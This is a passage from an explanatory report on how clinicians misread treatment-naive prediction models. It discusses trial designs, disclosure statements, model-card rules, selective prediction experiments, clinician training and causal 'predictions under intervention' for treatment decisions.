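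Correcting only one of a clinician's mistaken beliefs can also make decisions worse. Suppose a clinician believes that past patients received 6 units on average, when they actually received 12, and that a patient who weighs 80 would live for 11 months without chemotherapy, when the correct figure is 4. From the prediction of 16 months, the clinician infers an effect of (16 − 11) ÷ 6 = 0.83 months per unit and gives 20 units, the better choice. If training corrects only the belief about the dose, the clinician will infer 5 ÷ 12 = 0.42 months per unit and give 10 units. The auditors should therefore simulate the beliefs users will hold after training as well as those they hold now.

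Researchers could validate the audit by using it to predict the decisions of a group of clinicians, then giving the clinicians the model and comparing their actual decisions with the predictions. They would also need to show that the training changes the intended belief and improves decisions.

### Trials in hospitals

The most direct test of a model's effect on patients is a cluster randomised trial, in which researchers randomly choose which groups of clinicians have access to the model. Both papers by van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend this design. Clinicians in the trial have their own beliefs about the training population, so the difference in patients' outcomes between the groups includes any harm or benefit from those beliefs.

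A cheaper alternative uses data from an existing trial of the treatment. Researchers select the patients whose randomly assigned treatment matched the one a model-based rule would have recommended, and calculate their average outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues note in *From algorithms to action* that this method does not account for clinicians who depart from the rule. It also cannot detect clinicians' mistaken beliefs about the training population, because no clinician interprets the model's predictions.

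A cluster trial can miss harm if it reports only an average. Suppose a model lengthens survival by two months for the patients of 80 clinicians and shortens it by five months for the patients of 20 others. If all the clinicians treat the same number of patients, the average gain is 0.6 months. To look for this harm, researchers could record clinicians' beliefs about past care before the trial, then compare patient survival between clinicians who hold the same belief but differ in whether they have access to the model.

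Training users is also part of the intervention. Nyberg and colleagues note that proper training can set participants' prior beliefs, but that trials do not always deliver it as planned. If clinicians in a trial learn how past patients were treated, the result applies to the model combined with that training. A hospital that installs only the software may get a worse result. To separate their effects, a trial could give one group the model alone, another the model and the training, and a third neither.

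Many trials instead randomise individual patients, so the same clinician sees the prediction for some and not others. This can hide the harm from a mistaken belief. Once the clinician in the chemotherapy example has inferred an effect of 0.4 from one prediction, they may also give 10 units to the next patient, for whom they see no prediction. Both patients can expect to live 14 months, so the trial would find no difference between them. If the trial randomised clinicians, it would compare 14 months with 24.

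A trial's design can also change how far people follow a model. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, suggest that people may rely on a tool more if they see it more often. Suppose a tool would raise the treatment rate by 20 percentage points if doctors always followed its recommendations. In a trial that randomises patients, doctors see the tool for half their patients and follow it half the time when they disagree with it, so the trial would find an increase of 10 points. If the tool were introduced for every patient, doctors would follow it 70% of the time when they disagree, and the increase would be 14 points.

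A trial that randomises patients could also exaggerate the tool's effect, because doctors with limited time may respond to a smaller share of high-risk warnings as the number of warnings grows. Doctors may also stop following a tool after seeing it make mistakes, so the result can depend on which version researchers test.

Raji and Liu applied these ideas to data from a trial in Wisconsin, in which one judge saw a risk score for only half the defendants. In their simulations, varying how often each judge saw the score changed its estimated effect on decisions by up to a factor of ten for non-white women, but made little difference for white men. The researchers chose the rules that the simulated judges followed, so the size of these effects among real judges or clinicians is unknown.

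## Ways to correct or avoid the mistaken belief

The clinician who overestimates the chemotherapy doses that past patients received gives the wrong dose after seeing a correct prediction of 16 months. A hospital could tell this clinician the actual doses, hide the prediction, train the clinician to interpret it, or replace it with a prediction that does not depend on past patients' doses.

| Remedy | What it can fix | What it requires | How it can fail |
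|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Ignorance of who past patients were and how doctors treated them | Records of past treatment, and a place where clinicians will see the statement | Clinicians do not read it or cannot work out what it implies |
| Withholding predictions | Wrong predictions for unfamiliar patients | A way to recognise those patients | Clinicians read meaning into the missing prediction, and still see correct predictions that they misread |
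| User training | Mistaken beliefs about a particular model | The same facts as disclosure, and time to teach them | It corrects one belief but not another, or goes out of date |
| Predictions under intervention | The need to know about past treatment at all | Trial data, or records of whatever influenced both treatment and outcome | An unrecorded factor distorts the predictions |

### What a useful disclosure contains

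Van Geloven and colleagues want developers to state which treatment decision they intend a model to inform, how past patients came to receive that treatment and how the developers handled it in the analysis. They also want this information to reach the people who use the model. For an invented cancer model, a short statement might read:

> This score estimates the risk of death within one year of diagnosis. It assumes that doctors will treat this patient as four hospitals treated similar patients between 2018 and 2022. Of those patients, 80% had surgery, usually within six weeks of diagnosis. Surgeons preferred to operate on fitter patients, and the records do not fully capture fitness. The model does not use surgery as an input, and it counts deaths whether or not the patient had surgery. The score is therefore neither the risk with surgery nor the risk without it, and it does not show how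 much surgery would help. The data included nobody over 85.

The 80% refers to patients like the one on the screen because an overall figure can mislead even when it is correct. In the earlier example, doctors treated 90% of group A and 10% of group B, which came to half of all patients. A clinician who applied that overall figure to group A would estimate its risk without treatment at 16% instead of 40%.

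Software could prevent this mistaken belief by showing the propensity score, the probability that a patient with given characteristics received the treatment. *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* (Gutman, Sheiba and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a record of actual clinical practice. Developers can often estimate it from the data they used to build the model.

A clinician who knows this figure can combine the prediction with evidence from trials. Suppose trials have shown that surgery cuts the risk of death to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. If u is the patient's risk without surgery and p is the share of similar past patients who had it, then

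predicted risk = p × u/4 + (1 − p) × u.

If a model predicts a 16% risk and surgery cuts risk by three quarters, the benefit of surgery depends on how many of the training patients had it. If 80% did, this patient's risk without surgery is 40%, and surgery would lower it by 30 percentage points. If 20% did, the risk without surgery is about 19%, and surgery would lower it by only 14 points.

This calculation assumes that the patients who had surgery were otherwise like those who did not. Suppose instead that surgeons chose the fitter 80%, whose risk without surgery would have been 30%, and that the other 20% had a risk of 50%. The model would still predict 16% (0.8 × 7.5% + 0.2 × 50%), but the average risk without surgery would be 34%, not 40%. Clinicians can learn of this problem from the sentence about fitness in the sample but cannot use that sentence to correct it.

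Few clinicians would do this algebra during a consultation, and in the myeloma experiment many physicians kept their choice even after a much simpler warning. The format of a disclosure matters too. Mingels showed interviewees three existing formats: Model Cards (written for developers), Model Facts (based on the fact boxes used for medicines) and the TRIPOD+AI checklist. The interviewees thought none was sufficient alone. They criticised warnings as vague and easy to miss, and wanted a short statement inside the clinical software, with more detail on request.

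### Reporting guidelines and the law

TRIPOD+AI, the reporting guideline by Collins and colleagues, asks researchers to describe any treatments that participants received and explain how they handled them, "if relevant". That covers several sentences of the sample statement. But researchers may decide that treatment is not relevant, and few users of the model will read the journal article where they report it. Mingels notes that AI developers often fail to follow reporting standards. Van Geloven and colleagues propose adding the prediction estimand to TRIPOD+AI and to PROBAST+AI, a tool for appraising published models.

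US federal rules went further by requiring information about a model to appear in the software itself, but the government has decided to repeal that requirement. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies electronic health record software. According to Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule*, certified products support care at more than 96% of American hospitals. From January 2025, certified products that supplied a predictive tool had to give users 31 facts about the tool, known as source attributes or a "model card".

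ONC's final rule *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), also called HTI-5, removes the model card requirement. It also ends developers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools as a condition of certification. The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, the audit office of Congress. ONC had originally planned to abolish 34 of its 60 certification criteria, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. It eventually abolished 14, but still ended the model card requirement (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*).

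One of ONC's reasons for proposing to remove the cards was that clinicians rarely opened them while caring for patients. Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) accepts this but argues that the cards were mainly useful to the hospital staff who buy and oversee software. Some public comments on the proposal made the same point, and a large majority opposed the removal. The argument has some force for information about past treatment, because a committee that knows how past patients were treated can decide whether a model suits a particular decision, even if no clinician reads the card.

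The cards may have contained little about how patients in the training data were treated, though. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) lists the intended use, target patients, known risks, nature of the training data and external validation among the required facts. Neither that summary nor Nonalgorithmic's mentions past treatment, although neither lists all 31 items. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to demand the same facts in their purchase contracts, and again whenever a developer updates a model. A hospital could also ask for details of past treatment.

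Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to supply instructions for use that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks and, where appropriate, relevant information about the training data. It does not specifically mention past treatment. High-risk systems include AI in medical devices that need outside assessment, but the requirement did not yet apply to those devices in late 2026. The Act as adopted in 2024 set a start date of August 2027 for them, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay until as late as August 2028.

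### Withholding unreliable predictions

Software can hide predictions that are likely to be wrong instead of describing the model's limits. Researchers call this selective prediction, and it could help with patients unlike those in the training data. In scenario K of the myeloma experiment, the model had no data on patients with kidney disease, yet its predictions led 23 of 32 physicians to change treatment. If the software had shown no prediction, those physicians would not have had that reason to switch.

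Researchers usually assume that clinicians told a prediction has been hidden will decide as they would without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this assumption with 259 clinicians from nine American states. The clinicians read cases based on real hospital patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to give each patient antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for COPD. A patient could have any combination of the three conditions, or none, and the AI tool scored each condition separately.

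All the clinicians first treated three patients without AI. For the next six patients, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every prediction and 134 to use a version that replaced some predictions with the message "the model defers to you". The researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide. They hid every wrong prediction, and also some correct ones because a real system would make mistakes. The correct ones made up about 11% of those hidden.

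The table covers only the decisions for which the selective version hid the prediction.

| | Correct decisions | Unneeded treatments given | Needed treatments missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| All predictions shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Unreliable predictions hidden | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding predictions eliminated almost all of the extra unneeded treatment but none of the extra missed treatment. Of every 100 treatments that patients needed, clinicians missed 31 without AI and 42 when the software hid its prediction. This difference was statistically significant, but the remaining gap in accuracy (62% without AI and 55% with hidden predictions) was not. Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreatment may be more harmful than overtreatment in acute respiratory failure.

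Some clinicians may have taken a hidden prediction to mean that the AI had not found the condition. Clinicians may also have thought more readily of the conditions whose scores were still visible. The order of the cases could have contributed too, because the cases without AI always came first. The order would not affect the comparison between the two randomised groups, which missed almost the same share of needed treatments.

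A hospital cannot check predictions against diagnoses it does not yet have, so it would need another way to decide which predictions to hide. If the data has a known gap, a simple rule may be enough, such as giving no prediction for patients with kidney disease. It is harder to recognise a patient who is unusual in a way that nobody anticipated.

Selective prediction hides only predictions that are likely to be wrong, so it cannot correct a clinician's mistaken belief about how the training patients were treated. The prediction of 16 months' survival is correct for patients treated as the training patients were, so even a perfect system would show it. A later check against outcomes would probably not flag it either, because the clinician's lower dose leaves survival close to the prediction.

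A hospital could go further and stop using treatment-naive models for treatment decisions. The preprint by van Geloven and colleagues mentions limiting such models to other purposes, such as planning care and offering patients psychological support. This would prevent harm from mistaken beliefs about past treatment, but clinicians who underestimate a drug would no longer learn from the predictions. The restriction would also be hard to enforce, because a doctor who has seen a survival forecast while planning care cannot easily forget it when choosing a drug. Planning and treatment are also closely linked. In the trial at nine cancer clinics, conversations prompted by predictions were followed by less chemotherapy near the end of life.

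### Training users

The clinicians in the selective prediction experiment received very brief training. Before continuing, those whose cases would include hidden predictions had to confirm that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" and that they should make their own assessment. They still missed more treatments than they had without AI. Jabbour and colleagues think formal training might work better.

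Experience with decision support tools might also help. Among the 78 clinicians in the whole study who had used one in practice, hiding predictions raised the rate of missed treatments by 2 percentage points compared with no AI, versus 13 points among the other 181. This is weak evidence for training clinicians, because the researchers did not test whether the difference was statistically significant. The experienced clinicians were also older and more likely to be male and to be physicians.

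A course on how patients in the training data were treated could begin with the cancer patient whose predicted survival of two months supports opposite treatments. It would then cover which similar patients in the particular model's training data doctors had treated, with what, when and why. Users could practise by making two decisions about the same patient, each based on a different treatment history for the training population, and comparing their answers.

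Training can improve clinicians' decisions even if it only partly corrects their belief. In the chemotherapy example, lowering a clinician's estimate of the extra dose from 20 units to 8 would be enough to make them choose the better dose, although the true figure was 2.

If nobody knows how past patients were treated, a course can only teach clinicians to be less sure about it, which was enough to prevent the harm in the earlier example with good trial evidence. But clinicians who are less sure about past care also learn less from a prediction. Take the clinician who wrongly believes that the drug adds only 0.3 months per unit (standard deviation 0.1) but correctly believes that the extra dose averaged 2 units. If their standard deviation for the extra dose is 1 unit, the prediction of 16 months raises their estimate of the effect to about 0.8 months per unit. If it is 5 units, the same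 simplified calculation gives only about 0.5, because they attribute more of the surprise to past doses. They then expect the higher dose to add about five months, which is right at the threshold. Teaching the facts about past care is therefore better when they are available.

Facts about a model's training population can change when a hospital retrains the model on newer records, so a course that was accurate for one version may give clinicians a mistaken belief about the next. Published guidance offers little help with such details. In *Healthcare practitioner involvement in data-driven clinical decision support development and evaluation*, Evans, Bryant and colleagues reviewed 32 frameworks for developing, evaluating or reporting on decision support. Some recommended describing the expertise or training that users need, but nine made no recommendations about healthcare practitioners. Nyberg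 and colleagues propose tailoring training to users' beliefs, but neither they nor Hussain and colleagues tested whether teaching clinicians about past treatment changes their decisions.

### Predictions under intervention

Even well-trained clinicians have to work out what a treatment-naive prediction implies about treatment. A prediction under intervention gives them that information directly. In the chemotherapy example, such a model would predict 14 months with 10 units and 24 months with 20 units for a patient who weighs 80. A clinician who accepts these figures can see that the higher dose adds ten months, whether they think past patients received 12 units or 30. In the notation of the 2-Step Agent, the model supplies E[Y | x, do(A = a)] for each dose, which the clinician would otherwise have to derive from beliefs about past treatment.

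Developers cannot produce such predictions just by adding treatment as an input, as the PREDICT equations showed for blood pressure drugs. In the invented example of 1,000 people, a model that left out an earlier diagnosis of high blood pressure made the drug look harmful, because 80% of the people who took it had the diagnosis, compared with 20% of the others. The model gave a risk of 13.2% with the drug and 10.4% without it.

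To adjust for the diagnosis, developers calculate the risk separately for people with and without it, then average the results using the make-up of the whole group, which is half and half:

With the drug: 0.5 × 15% + 0.5 × 6% = 10.5%

Without the drug: 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 8% = 14%

The drug now correctly appears to reduce risk. A large randomised trial would give these figures without adjustment, because random assignment would put about the same share of people with the diagnosis in each group.

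The developers need data on the diagnosis, but the clinician may not have to enter it. Van Geloven and colleagues recommend choosing the model's inputs separately from the factors used for adjustment. Inputs must be available when the clinician makes the decision, but developers may be able to get the other factors from research records. If the diagnosis is readily available, including it as an input gives the clinician more specific predictions, such as 15% with the drug and 20% without it for a person with the diagnosis.

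Trials have limits as a source of these predictions beyond their size and strict entry criteria. If many participants stop taking a drug, a simple comparison of the two groups measures the effect of being assigned the drug rather than of taking it for years, so predicting the effect of long-term use requires adjustment even with trial data. Researchers have proposed combining trials with ordinary records to extend trial results to a broader range of patients.

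### What adjustment has to assume

Gutman and colleagues set out four conditions that together allow researchers to estimate a treatment's effect from ordinary records:

- One patient's treatment does not affect another patient's outcome, and the treatment does not come in different versions with different effects.
- The outcome in each patient's record is the one that follows from the treatment they actually received.
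- Every kind of patient had some chance of receiving each treatment.
- No unrecorded factor influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome.

The chemotherapy example does not meet the third condition, because almost no past patients received 20 units. Developers would need data on patients who received about that dose, preferably from a trial, unless they assumed that each extra unit helps as much as the ones before.

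Researchers cannot test the fourth condition with the data they have, and a larger dataset does not make it more likely to hold. If nobody had recorded the diagnosis in the blood pressure example, a model based on 10 million people would still give 13.2% with the drug and 10.4% without it. The same problem probably explains why Prosepe and colleagues' estimate of the Covid-19 risk without intensive care was too low.

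Sensitivity analysis can show how much such a gap might matter. Researchers assume that an unrecorded factor has a certain strength and calculate the range of treatment effects compatible with the data. Suppose a treatment appears to lower a patient's risk by 4 percentage points, but the range runs from a reduction of 9 points to an increase of 1. The treatment might then be harmful, and Gutman and colleagues suggest that the software could give no recommendation. Clinicians might misinterpret a missing recommendation too, as they did in the selective prediction experiment.

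### An example from heart failure

Gutman and colleagues applied this approach to patients hospitalized with acute heart failure who developed a kidney injury. Doctors treat heart failure with diuretics, which remove excess fluid, but removing too much can reduce the blood supply to the organs. Once the kidneys are injured, doctors are often unsure what dose to give. The researchers used patient records to estimate how each treatment option would affect each patient, then turned the estimates into a rule that recommends a treatment.

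To validate such a rule, researchers estimate its policy value, which is the average outcome if every patient received the treatment the rule recommends. One standard method uses the patients whose doctors chose that treatment, and gives more weight to those for whom the choice was unusual. If only 20% of a certain kind of patient received the recommended treatment, each patient who received it counts as five. The researchers then compare the result with the average outcome under the care doctors actually gave.

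The results suggested that following the recommendations could improve outcomes compared with current practice. This evidence is weaker than a trial's because the validation depends on the same untestable condition as the model. If doctors chose a treatment because of something they saw at the bedside but did not record, both the recommendations and their estimated benefit could be wrong. The estimate also assumes that doctors would follow the recommendations.

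Clinicians cannot tell from the predictions alone whether developers have adjusted for the factors that influenced doctors' choice of treatment. In the myeloma experiment, for example, the disclosure described a separate model for each drug. Predictions from two such models can differ because the drugs work differently or because doctors gave them to different kinds of patients. Developers of a model that offers predictions under intervention therefore still need to disclose how they separated the treatment's effect from doctors' reasons for choosing it.
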